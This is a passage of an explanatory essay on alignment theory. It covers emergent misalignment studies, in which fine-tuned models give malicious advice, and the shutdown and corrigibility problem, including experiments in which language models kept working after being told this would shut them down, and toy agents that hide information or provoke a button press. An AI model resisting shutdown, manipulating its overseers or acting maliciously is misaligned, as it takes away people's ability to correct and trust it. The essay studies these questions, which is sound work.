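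*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares the learning of concepts to the evolution of body shapes. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to swim fast, but squid, which have no spine, evolved a different body for swimming fast. Learners may similarly converge on a concept only while they have similar designs and face similar pressures. Image classifiers label ordinary pictures of apples as people do, but a barely visible change to the pixels can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. When researchers trained classifiers to give consistent answers at several resolutions at once, the changes that caused such errors began to make sense to people. For example, the change that made a cloud register as a mountain added a dark outline and turned the white into snow. A network could learn the human-like concept from the same kind of pictures, but whether it did depended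 on its design.

Most comparisons between networks use ordinary inputs, where Ana and her phone usually arrive together, so "Ana has arrived" and "Ana's phone has arrived" would look like the same concept. To tell them apart, we need cases where the phone travels without her. A system that searches hard for low-effort solutions is likely to produce such cases itself.

### Two players at one board

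Perfect translation between two agents' concepts would not determine whether their goals agree. Two chess players can share every concept that matters in the game, such as forks, pins and checkmate, and agree about who is winning. If White values a white win at 1, a draw at ½ and a black win at 0, and Black values them at 0, ½ and 1, their alignment score is 0. We can be sure of that score only because both players mean the same thing by a win.

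An AI system that predicts people well may therefore represent what they want quite accurately. As one reply to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* points out, there is little reason to expect those representations to shape the system's own goals in a way we would like. A chess player, for example, has to understand what the opponent wants in order to prevent it.

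## Whether values and alignment are natural concepts for trained models

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then building more complex machines that would find our happiness rewarding. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces. Hibbard thought this absurd, since any superintelligent machine could tell a smiley face from a person. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky accepted that it could tell them apart, but asked why it would put them in different categories.

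### Smiley faces the size of molecules

Yudkowsky's argument, which he also develops in other essays, has roughly six steps:

1. As with green and grue, labelled examples fit many concepts, and the one a learner settles on depends on how it generalises. There are 2 to the power of 2^65,536 ways to divide the black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels into smiles and other things.
2. If we want a concept for prediction, the world helps us choose one. When purple, egg-shaped objects usually turn out to be flexible, anyone who needs to predict flexibility has a reason to group them together.
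3. The boundaries of other concepts depend on what we care about. Suppose one poison destroys a kidney, and another destroys most of the brain but leaves the body breathing. We call only the second one fatal, because a brain matters more to us than a kidney.
4. New cases can raise considerations that had no influence on the old labels. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece can't teach a learner whether switching off life support is murder, because nobody in ancient Greece was on life support.
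5. A learner without our values therefore has no reason to extend such a concept to new cases as we would.
6. A powerful system will meet many new cases, and will create some of them itself.

The argument also applies to non-moral concepts, such as "paperclip". In an office, we can check whether an odd-looking object is a paperclip by trying to hold paper together with it. But if we valued paperclips for their own sake, this test wouldn't tell us whether a paperclip too small to see should count. Yudkowsky concludes that even someone who wanted nothing but paperclips would find it hard to get a machine to make the right ones.

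The weakest step is the claim that a learner without our values has no reason to draw category boundaries where we do, since it may have to predict people who have those values. A language model trained on medical reports has to learn which poisonings doctors call fatal, whether or not it cares about brains. One critic reported that a language model classified the molecular smiley face the same way Yudkowsky would.

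This reply works less well when people haven't yet made up their minds. To work out how "murder" applies to life support, a learner in ancient Greece would have had to predict the outcome of an argument that nobody had started. The learner might have managed this if the argument could end in only one way. But if the outcome depended on who spoke first, there was no boundary yet to find.

### What an outsider could learn

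Ethics has a similar dispute. The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1981 that the actions we call kind may have nothing in common that we could state without using evaluative words. It may be kind to tell one friend the truth about his singing and cruel to tell another. An outsider who didn't understand our concerns from the inside could memorise our past verdicts but couldn't reliably apply the word to new cases. Philosophers call such concepts "shapeless".

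Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith objected that people learn words like "kind" from a limited number of examples and then largely agree about new cases. They argued that this would be a miracle if the examples had nothing in common, so there must be a pattern, even if nobody can put it into words. McDowell's defenders can reply that the pattern is kindness itself, and that only people with the right concerns can see it.

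Simon Blackburn's objection is more relevant to trained models. He argued that the things people react to in a certain way may have nothing else in common, simply because the human reaction is irregular. If that is true of jokes, someone with no sense of humour couldn't find a formula for what is funny by studying jokes alone, but they could still learn to predict laughter by studying the people who laugh.

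Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on McDowell's strong claim, because a learner could fail to learn "good" even if a description of it exists, perhaps one as long as a description of a human brain. But if the description's length is the only difficulty, more data and a better model of people should make "good" easier to learn.

### Learning values as one learns trees

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) gives a reason to expect that training a model to predict could be enough for it to form a concept of human values. It argues that a simulation of every molecule in some people would predict everything they do, so their values must be in it somewhere, but we wouldn't know where to look. The same is true of trees in a simulated forest. Yet in neural networks trained to predict images, a single neuron or a simple combination of neurons often responds to trees. Wentworth thinks this is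 because networks don't have the capacity to track every molecule, so they rely on summaries, and "tree" is a natural one.

He thinks "human" is a natural concept for the same reason, and that humans have values much as trees have branching patterns. Evolution produced both our values and trees haphazardly, yet networks represent trees without difficulty. He gave a 70% chance that a broad range of systems trained for prediction would develop a simple representation of human values.

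The next stage is to train such a system on what people say they want. Suppose Ana rates her trips, but her ratings also depend on the weather. A system that already has a representation of what she wants can use it to predict the ratings fairly well. Modelling how she fills in the form would predict them better, but if the ratings are noisy enough, the system may never learn to do so. Training would then have made what Ana wants the system's target, instead of her ratings. For this to work, the ratings have to be accurate enough for training to favour the right concept, but so noisy that the system doesn't learn their flaws. Wentworth accepts that there may be no level of noise that meets both conditions. He gave this stage a 10–20% chance of working if the first stage succeeds. He put the chance of the whole path working at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long run.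 He thought the most likely failure was that developers would keep whichever systems *looked* as though they were working.

Wentworth later distinguished between human values and the things people care about. He said that his 70% had been for the claim that the things people care about are natural concepts, and that he would now say at least 85%. He was less sure about human values themselves, mainly because they can vary so much between cultures. (The original essay does say "human values", so this looks more like a correction than a clarification.)

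The distinction between sharing a person's concepts and knowing how she weighs them matters for any measure of alignment. Ana cares about arriving on time, the cost of the trip and whether Ben is happy. An assistant might have all three concepts exactly as she does and still not know how much lateness she would accept to save Ben an unpleasant journey.

### What this agent wants

What a particular person wants may be a natural concept even if there is no single set of human values. Suppose the trains stop running an hour before Ana's meeting. An observer who knows only her habits can't say what she will do next, but one who knows she wants to be at the meeting can predict that she will look for a bus, then a taxi, then a way to join by phone. What she wants also shows up in her bookings, messages and complaints, so an observer can work it out from several separate sources, much as with a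 natural latent. Any system that has to predict people therefore has a reason to represent what each of them wants.

The same reasoning may apply to what people would want after more thought. Knowing the right answers helps to predict the mistakes students will make in an exam. Similarly, a system that predicts how people will try to describe their ultimate values would be more accurate if it modelled the values themselves, assuming they exist.

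Alignment itself might be useful for prediction too. According to *Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?*, concepts such as "betrayal" and "fairness" are as natural as "tree" for a model that learns to predict the whole internet, because so much of what people do and write depends on them. The concepts don't have to be well defined, since the model only needs to learn them as loosely as people do. Betrayal is a particularly good example because, to recognise it in a novel or a court case, a reader has to know what one person wanted, what another did, and that the second was supposed to be on the first one's side.

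A model that predicts a person's behaviour well needn't separate what they want from their mistakes as we do. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that many combinations of preferences and biases produce the same behaviour, and a model can use whichever is most convenient. It would probably also represent several things that we call "what a person wants", such as what they say they want and what they tend to choose, so we would still have to pick one as the target for alignment.

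### From insecure code to bank robbery

A series of experiments shows how trained models extend a concept like "bad". In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o by training it further on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The model began to give malicious answers even to questions that had nothing to do with programming, though it could have learned only to write insecure code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It disappeared when the users in the examples asked for the same flawed code for a class on computer security. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025), experts surveyed before the result was published hadn't expected anything like it.

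*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. The researchers asked the fine-tuned models 44 questions and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted something illegal or unethical. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded another model, o3-mini, for wrong answers without showing it any examples. A reward contains much less information than a written answer, so they suspect that training activated something the model already represented.

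They found it using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into many components, ideally ones that people can interpret. Out of 2.1 million components, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training, then tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. Ten had a strong influence on misbehaviour. Strengthening one that they call the "toxic persona" made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to undo the effects of training on insecure code.

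Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar components in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single component made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text related to these components and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

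These results are evidence against the claim that a learner without our values has no reason to group things as we do. Insecure code and advice to rob a bank have little in common except that people disapprove of both. The models seem to have learned this grouping by predicting what people write, so it is weak evidence for the broader claim that many different learners would form the same concept, because another learner might form it only if it also studied people.

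### One direction or several

How general the learned concept is remains disputed. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues looked for a single direction in a network's activity that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. They found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice had very similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.)

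Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, obtained similar results only when the training sets had similar formats. The table shows the average similarity between the directions they found after training the same model on two different sets.

| Model | First training set | Second training set | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice | Risky financial advice | 0.77 |
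| Olmo | Bad medical advice | Insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice | Unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice | The same advice written as code | 0.46 |

They also tried removing directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Without any intervention, 4.48% of its answers were misaligned. Removing the direction found in that model reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. So the two directions don't represent a single concept of badness that both models share.

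The row for unpopular tastes is more surprising. Training on harmless preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, shifts the model in almost the same direction as training on dangerous medical advice. The model may therefore be grouping answers by whether people would dislike them, though most of us wouldn't call an answer "malicious" for that reason alone.

Li and colleagues also found that misbehaviour is less general than it looks. They collected 822 real user requests and compared the original model's internal activity on each one with its activity on the training examples. The less similar the activity was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training set. This figure somewhat overstates the relationship, since it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 requests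 and from the layer of each network where the relationship was strongest. But the pattern also appeared at many other layers.

They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't simply give a model an evil persona. When they instead told four models to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08, but individual results ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so the average is a poor summary of the individual models. The pattern also rules out only a persona that is equally active everywhere. People can be spiteful at work and pleasant at home, and a model may likewise have learned a character that appears mainly in conversations like those in its training.

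Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that some reported effects depend on superficial features of the data. They trained one model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. Forty good examples were enough to restore its behaviour, and the second round of bad advice had no effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round made the model misbehave again. They also found that although the model had started to answer innocent questions harmfully, its results on a standard test of whether models help with harmful requests changed little, which is odd if it had acquired a generally malicious character.

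### Why the broad lesson is easier

One possible reason models acquire broad misbehaviour from narrow examples is that the broad lesson is easier to learn. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarises a second study by Soligo and colleagues, which tested this. They found that general misalignment was much easier to achieve, by measures of efficiency and stability, than misalignment confined to one subject. An assistant that gives bad advice about hotels but good advice about everything else has to learn both a rule and an exception.

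Zhang and colleagues trained one model on risky financial advice under several schedules for the size of the training steps. They were looking for a narrower solution, in which the model learned the advice equally well but misbehaved less elsewhere, and found no meaningful difference between the schedules. This is only modest evidence that narrow solutions are rare, because none of the schedules specifically discouraged broad misbehaviour.

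A model may also learn a lesson easily because the lesson destroys something the model learned earlier, rather than because it uses a concept. Developers train models to be safe before release, and any further training might weaken that training. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this when they fine-tuned models on either the most popular or the least popular answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The unpopular answers caused more broad misbehaviour, but the popular ones also caused some, even though they weren't malicious.

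Loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation, though. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments with a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It was slightly misaligned to begin with, scoring 7% because of bad answers in a few areas, but training on bad advice made it broadly misaligned, like the ordinary version. So the models probably connect different kinds of bad answers, but the connection depends on the format of the examples and doesn't closely match any human concept of evil.

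### Malicious to whom?

Even a concept that perfectly matched our concept of malice wouldn't be a concept of alignment, because malice is a trait of one agent, whereas alignment relates an agent to a particular principal. A gangster's bodyguard may be malicious and perfectly aligned with him. A kind stranger who gives the last train seat to whoever looks most tired isn't aligned with Ana if she wants the seat herself.

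The scoring in these experiments mostly doesn't depend on this relation. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent or promotes something illegal or unethical, whoever the model is working for. The computer security control comes closer to testing it, since the code stays the same and only the user's wishes change. The broad misbehaviour disappears when the user wants the flawed code. But a trait could also explain this, because giving students the code they asked for isn't malicious.

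To test for the relation, we would have to change the principal and keep everything else the same. Suppose one seat is left on the train, and Ana and Ben both want it. We tell a model that it works for one of them, show it an assistant's decision to give the seat to Ana, and look for something inside the model that tracks whether the decision is aligned. Different concepts predict different results:

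| What the model represents | Response if the assistant works for Ana | Response if it works for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious character | Low | Low |
| Good for Ana | High | High |
| Serves its principal | High | Low |

If a component of the model tracks service to a principal, the component's response should reverse whenever we swap the principals. Weakening the component should also make Ana's assistant tend to favour Ben and Ben's assistant tend to favour Ana. Strengthening a component for malice might instead lead either assistant to cancel both tickets.

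A model might pass by matching names, so some cases should reveal the principal only indirectly, such as by saying who hired or pays the assistant. We should also look for the component in stories about travel and then test it on stories about lawyers, estate agents and football managers. Some principals should want things that most people wouldn't, such as the worst seat on the train, because otherwise a model could pass by favouring what most people want.

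The most demanding version changes the principal during the task. Ana leaves her job halfway through planning a trip, and Ben takes over the account. An assistant that has learned what is good for Ana will keep booking the window seats she likes, while one that has learned to serve its principal should start asking what Ben likes. We could then change Ben's preferences too. An assistant that adapts to both changes behaves as if it represents alignment as a relation, though it could be adapting for the wrong reasons.

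### Knowing and caring

People have argued about whether Yudkowsky's early essays claimed that a machine wouldn't understand our values, or only that it wouldn't care about them. *Magical Categories* contains both claims. Most of it is about how hard it is to convey the boundary of a concept like "good". But it also says that a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile would still be disastrous, because once it was powerful enough it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Evidence that language models understand our values weakens only the claim that a machine wouldn't understand them. A model that knows what makes advice harmful can use that knowledge to avoid harm or to cause it.

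In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written when he was about to join the AI company Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees that a system can know what honesty means without being motivated by it. But he thinks having the concept early makes the motivation more likely. Evolution couldn't have made people care directly about spreading their genes, since for almost all of human history nobody had the concept. But AI systems learn what "honest" and "helpful" mean from human text before their developers start shaping their behavior. He also points out that researchers often find representations in models that people can understand, though he admits these may be the easiest to find.

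Carlsmith nevertheless thinks it quite plausible that the motivations of AI systems are, and will remain, strange in important ways, but he mainly argues that this needn't make them unsafe. If a system pursues a goal as hard as possible for ever, a small error in the goal may be disastrous. But if we want it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous options, it mostly needs motivations that apply to actions. Before sending Ana a message, such an assistant checks whether it would be a lie, as an honest person might, instead of calculating how to minimise the number of lies in the world.

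An AI assistant's concept of a lie could differ from ours in many cases without causing harm, as long as it rules out the dangerous actions the assistant has a chance to take. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which make some mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use, even on pictures unlike those in their training.

It is hard to predict what a system with a strange motivation will do in an unfamiliar situation. Suppose the assistant avoids telling Ana anything that contradicts the booking record. While it can only read the record, we can't distinguish this from honesty. Then an update lets it edit the record, and it can change "car" to "train" before telling her that she is going by train. If it shared our concept of lying, we could predict that it wouldn't do this by asking whether it would be a lie. Carlsmith accepts that strange motivations are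 harder to predict in this way, and that this makes it harder to ensure that a system generalises safely.

The comparison with image classifiers also leaves out an important difference. An assistant that searches hard for plans, like the one that would send Ana's phone by courier, tends to find the gaps between its concepts and ours, whereas a classifier doesn't search for pictures it will get wrong. Carlsmith discusses this problem too, and observes that a powerful system with perfectly human-like scruples might still have some permitted way of taking over the world. He thinks the danger is smaller when a system has few such opportunities, so he would rely on strange motivations mainly in systems of intermediate ability, whose options we can still restrict. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motivations in systems more intelligent than people, and would want to stop doing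 so as soon as possible.

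## The argument that deference is unnatural

Suppose Ana's assistant cares about the wrong things but is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. She could then correct its mistakes as she found them, including mistakes about what she wants. Corrigibility therefore appeals to people who doubt that anyone can specify human values or train a machine to share them. An assistant that is trying to do what Ana wants would also usually stop when asked, but only because it takes her request as a sign of what she wants. Ideally, a corrigible assistant would accept correction and shutdown even if it were badly wrong about what she wants.

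### Adding a shutdown button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes four marks of a corrigible agent. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it changes itself or builds other systems.

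They then study a small part of this problem, an agent with a shutdown button. They look for a utility function that would

1. make the agent shut down when someone presses the button,
2. give it no reason to prevent the press,
3. give it no reason to cause the press,
4. make it build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands, and
5. otherwise leave it pursuing its normal goal.

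An agent that is penalised for deception but still gains from misleading its programmers will search for methods that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. Making the agent uncertain about its goal may not make it defer either. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction may be unsure which drugs satisfy people most, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging them.

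We could also give shutdown a value of its own. Suppose normal work is worth 10 to Ana's assistant and shutting down on request is worth c. There is a 50% chance Ana will press the shutdown button. The assistant can give up 1 unit of normal work to hide an awkward booking, which lowers the chance to 10%, or to provoke her, which raises it to 90%.

| What the assistant does | Expected value |
|---|---|
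| Leaves Ana alone | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c |
| Hides the booking | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c |
| Provokes her | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c |

The assistant does better by hiding the booking than by leaving her alone if c is below 7.75, and better by provoking her than by leaving her alone if c is above 10.25. If manipulation carries no penalty, only c = 10 avoids both problems. If the assistant then finds a deal that doubles the value of its work, 10 is too low. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both results. They warn that an agent that values shutdown too highly might do harm on purpose so that someone turns it off.

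A more careful method, utility indifference, adjusts the value of shutdown automatically. Write U_N for the normal utility function, U_S for one that rewards shutting down, and a for the agent's first action. If someone presses the button, the agent gets U_S plus a correction:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

Whatever the agent does first, it now expects as much utility whether or not the button is pressed, so it won't give up anything to make a press more or less likely. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists a further aim: an agent able to modify itself should want to keep the switch. The method of Soares and colleagues doesn't achieve this, because the correction compensates the agent for anything it would lose in a shutdown and so gives it no reason to keep its shutdown working. If it writes software to run construction machinery, it won't accept any inconvenience to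 make the machines stop when someone presses the button.

The agent might also press the button itself. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. But it can build an arm that presses the button on tails. Its compensation for a press equals what it expects to get when there is no press, and with the arm in place, the button goes unpressed only on heads. The agent then gets 10 whichever way the coin lands, so it prefers to build the arm. Such an agent would take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down if they failed.

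Soares and colleagues knew of no solution that met all five requirements. They also noticed a tension between the last two, because nobody has said how much normal work an agent should give up to preserve its ability to shut down. An agent that always put this ability first might use all its resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down.

### Why deference might not last

Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, thinks such difficulties have a general cause. His argument runs roughly as follows:

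1. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown and to keep the goal unchanged, because the goal is more likely to come about if the agent goes on pursuing it.
2. Deference is not a goal about outcomes. "Leave it to Ana" doesn't rank the states the world could end up in, so an agent doesn't arrive at it in the way it arrives at most plans.
3. People would therefore have to teach deference by example. A system can fit the examples with a pattern that covers familiar situations, such as asking before each booking, without being willing to accept correction in general.
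4. A stronger planner is better at getting round whatever stands between it and its goals, and a pattern of this kind is one more obstacle.
5. Deference will therefore tend to disappear as systems become more capable.

Yudkowsky concedes that deference probably has a core that is simpler than human values as a whole, but he thinks training on labelled examples is very unlikely to find it. He also argues that respect alone wouldn't be enough. He imagines people who meet an alien that eats babies. They could raise their children to revere the alien, but the children would stop deferring to it as they grew up and thought through what they themselves cared about.

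The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, restates the first premise with a pill that makes people want to murder. Someone who took it would enjoy murdering, but most of us would refuse it because we care about the victims now. An agent would similarly refuse a change of goals. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that developers might build in exceptions, so that a system suspends its problem-solving whenever its programmers try to correct it. They consider this fragile, and expect that trying to make a system both very capable and very corrigible would break one property or both.

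### Whether almost any goal resists correction

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the first premise. Even if survival would help an agent with one of its goals, it may not help with all of them together. An assistant that wants to find cheap fares and also wants to respect Ana's wishes has a reason to keep running and a reason to stop when she asks. If continuing to run would cause a catastrophe, that would also set back many of its goals.

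Elliott Thornley has proved a theorem that seems to support the premise. An agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. Thorstad objects that nobody in this model has asked the agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request can also warn an agent that carrying on would do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may not want to disobey.

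Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár reach a conclusion similar to Thornley's by assuming that a system is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have done well in training. In a new situation with many lasting alternatives to shutdown, few of these functions favour shutdown. Thorstad replies that by this reasoning a person who had never seen an unattended albino snake would be as likely to steal it as to walk away. People instead use what they already know about theft, and trained systems generalise in a similar way.

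He also describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models kept solving problems in 88–95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown lowered the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to shut down, so the original resistance may have come mostly from unclear instructions. But the experiment provides little evidence about Yudkowsky's fourth premise, which concerns much stronger planners with more to gain from resisting.

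Thorstad is right that the first premise doesn't follow merely from survival being useful. But his replies depend on the agent caring about people's wishes, or at least about the harm a request warns of, and corrigibility was meant to work without that concern. He also limits his argument to shutdown in a catastrophe, whereas the murder pill is about changing an agent's goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as bad for an agent with almost any goal, but only if the agent considers the goal settled. An agent that is unsure of its goal may benefit from an override.

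### Goals about how things happen

The second premise is false if it means that no utility function could represent deference. A utility function can rank whole histories, not just final states, so it can rank every history in which the assistant deceives Ana below every history in which it doesn't. People have preferences like this. Ana wants to reach her meeting, but she would hate to get there by pushing someone off the platform, even if the world would look much the same next year.

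Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that a capable agent can care about things other than future outcomes. It might choose plans partly for their results and partly for how well they fit the idea of people staying in control. Such an agent could still plan well, just as a person can plan a trip without considering every possible crime.

Goals about the past are not especially hard to train either. Programmers who reward a robot for every backflip are rewarding something that its final position doesn't show. But the robot only needs to learn one kind of backflip, whereas an assistant has to avoid every kind of manipulation, including kinds nobody has thought of. The second premise is therefore more convincing as a claim about the difficulty of covering every kind of manipulation. We can write down "no manipulation" as a preference over histories only if we can say which histories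 contain manipulation.

Perhaps only part of corrigibility is anti-natural. Nobody could tell from the state of the world in a hundred years whether an assistant manipulated Ana this week, so avoiding manipulation is hard to express as a ranking of final states. Accepting a change of goals may be easier to express that way. An assistant with no stake in whether its goals change also lacks one of the main reasons to manipulate the person who might change them. But the examples of the coin and the arm show that an agent can be indifferent on average to whether its button is pressed and still exploit the button.

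Recent formal work tries to build agents with the parts of deference that seem possible. Thornley proposes agents that prefer one future to another only if both last equally long. Such an agent cares how it spends two steps, or five, but has no preference between getting two and getting five. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave this way in small grids, where they collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length of game, while choosing the length almost at random.

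Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin before an early shutdown or 100 if it delays. An ordinary agent collects 100, while one that picks the length at random averages 50.5. The random agent still receives the maximum usefulness score, because Cullen and colleagues compare it with the best possible result for each length separately. The method's protection is also incomplete. If Ana wants to change the assistant's goal without changing how long it runs, the future in which she succeeds is as long as the one in which she fails, so the assistant can prefer that she fail.

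*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent five separate, ranked objectives: deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact, and the task itself. No gain on a lower objective can outweigh a loss on a higher one, and the proof allows for small errors in how the agent learns them. This settles how much work the agent should give up for the sake of the switch, since the switch always comes before the task. But the agent could still keep checking the higher objectives endlessly unless it can satisfy each one completely and move on to the next.

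*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) claims to turn any goal into one that meets all but the fourth of Soares and colleagues' requirements, with an extension to cover the fourth. It also claims that this works for an agent that knows of its own existence and knows that someone may change it. If its proofs hold up, the failures of 2015 don't show that corrigible goals are impossible. But the proofs don't refute Yudkowsky's third premise, because a system may not learn the goal its developers wrote down.

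### A roughly corrigible assistant

Christiano replies that training doesn't have to be exact. An assistant that is roughly corrigible and mostly does what Ana wants will point out its own flaws and help her fix them, because she wants it to become more corrigible. Christiano compares corrigibility to a broad basin, in which a ball released anywhere near the bottom rolls towards the bottom. *The Veto Variable* describes this kind of reply as the strongest objection to its own argument. Training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown might make corrigibility stable, in which case the argument would apply only where the training fails to carry over to new situations.

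The basin involves two claims, that a corrigible agent will stay corrigible and that a partly corrigible one will become more so. One critic disputes the first with a story, adapted here to Ana and Ben. The assistant, which has learned to adopt Ana's attitudes, discovers how much she loves Ben and comes to care about him too. Then it wonders what would happen if Ana ever tried to hurt him, and resolves to obey her always except in that case. It is no longer fully corrigible, although each step seemed to grow out of its devotion to her.

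A defender answered that any goal can drift like this. An AI system built to make money might decide that it would perform better if it enjoyed the work, and end up working unpaid. This is a fair reply to the suggestion that corrigibility is uniquely unstable. But the basin was meant to correct such drift, and the story describes a change that the assistant wouldn't want to reverse.

The second claim has a similar limit, because a partly corrigible agent helps to repair only the flaws that leave its willingness to accept repairs intact. If the assistant misunderstands "window seat", it will welcome an explanation, but if it follows earlier instructions whenever they conflict with later ones, Ana can't fix this by telling it to put later ones first. People who disagree about the basin mostly disagree about how many flaws such an agent would help to repair, which is an empirical question.

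Christiano and Yudkowsky may also mean different things by "corrigible". For Christiano, the assistant accepts correction as part of helping Ana. Yudkowsky wants a separate safeguard that would still work if the assistant were wrong about what helps her. Christiano's version may be easier to train, but it gives less protection in that case, when we need it most.

### Deference as the only goal

In *0. CAST* (2024), Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that developers should remove the conflict in the first premise by making corrigibility a system's only goal. A system asked both to cure cancer and to be corrigible has a reason to resist shutdown, since it can't cure cancer once it is off. A system whose only goal is corrigibility has no such reason. It shouldn't even resist if its principal decides to remove its corrigibility, because resisting would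 itself be incorrigible.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes a system whose goal is to empower chosen people to guide, correct and control it. The system would have no moral values of its own, so much would depend on who those people were. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms called the plan extremely dangerous and said slowing down AI development would be much wiser. He also said essentially nobody had tested the idea in practice.

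Harms later found a serious error in his mathematical definition of the goal, which was for the system to maximise a person's power. He had defined power as the average score in one imaginary case minus the average score in another. In the first case, the person acts on randomly chosen values, which may differ from their real ones, and we score the result by the values they acted on. In the second, they act on their real values, and we score the result by an unrelated set.

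Suppose Ana is equally likely to be a train-lover, who values the train at 1 and the car at 0, or a car-lover, who values them the other way round. Both types value being stranded at −10. The table compares a system that always does as she asks with one that strands her whenever her request matches her real values.

| | Always obeys | Strands her when request and values match |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, first case | 1 | −4.5 |
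| Average score, second case | 0.5 | −10 |
| Power | 0.5 | 5.5 |

In the first case, the second system strands her half the time and obeys her otherwise, which gives −4.5. In the second case, it always strands her. The minus sign turns stranding her into a large bonus, so the definition ranks this system higher by a wide margin. In real life, people's requests usually match their values, and a powerful system of this kind would ruin things for nearly everyone.

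Dropping the second case removes the bonus for doing harm, but Harms found that a system might then gather power for itself whenever a request was unclear, because power is useful under most sets of values. He discarded the formalism but still favours making corrigibility the only goal. The error in this definition shows how easily a formula that sounds like deference can reward something else, though it doesn't show that every definition will fail.

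Harms has also become less confident in the basin. Two systems may behave almost equally corrigibly but need completely different designs, so there may be no path of small improvements from one to the other. He compares testing an AI system to repairing an engine that makes a grinding noise. The fault may remain after the noise stops, and normally we would find out by driving the car. With a sufficiently powerful AI system, running it to find out could cause a catastrophe. Harms now thinks developers would need a much better theory of how such systems work to know which warning signs to look for.

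### A payoff only the human knows

According to the fourth premise, planning erodes deference. Assistance games are a counterexample, because deferring can be the best plan in them. The agent tries to maximise the human's payoff, but only the human knows what it is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple case in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the human to approve it or switch the robot off.

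Suppose Ana's assistant finds a non-refundable hotel room. Booking it is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and she knows which. If the assistant switches itself off, she gets 0.

- Booking at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Asking first is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she stops the bad booking.

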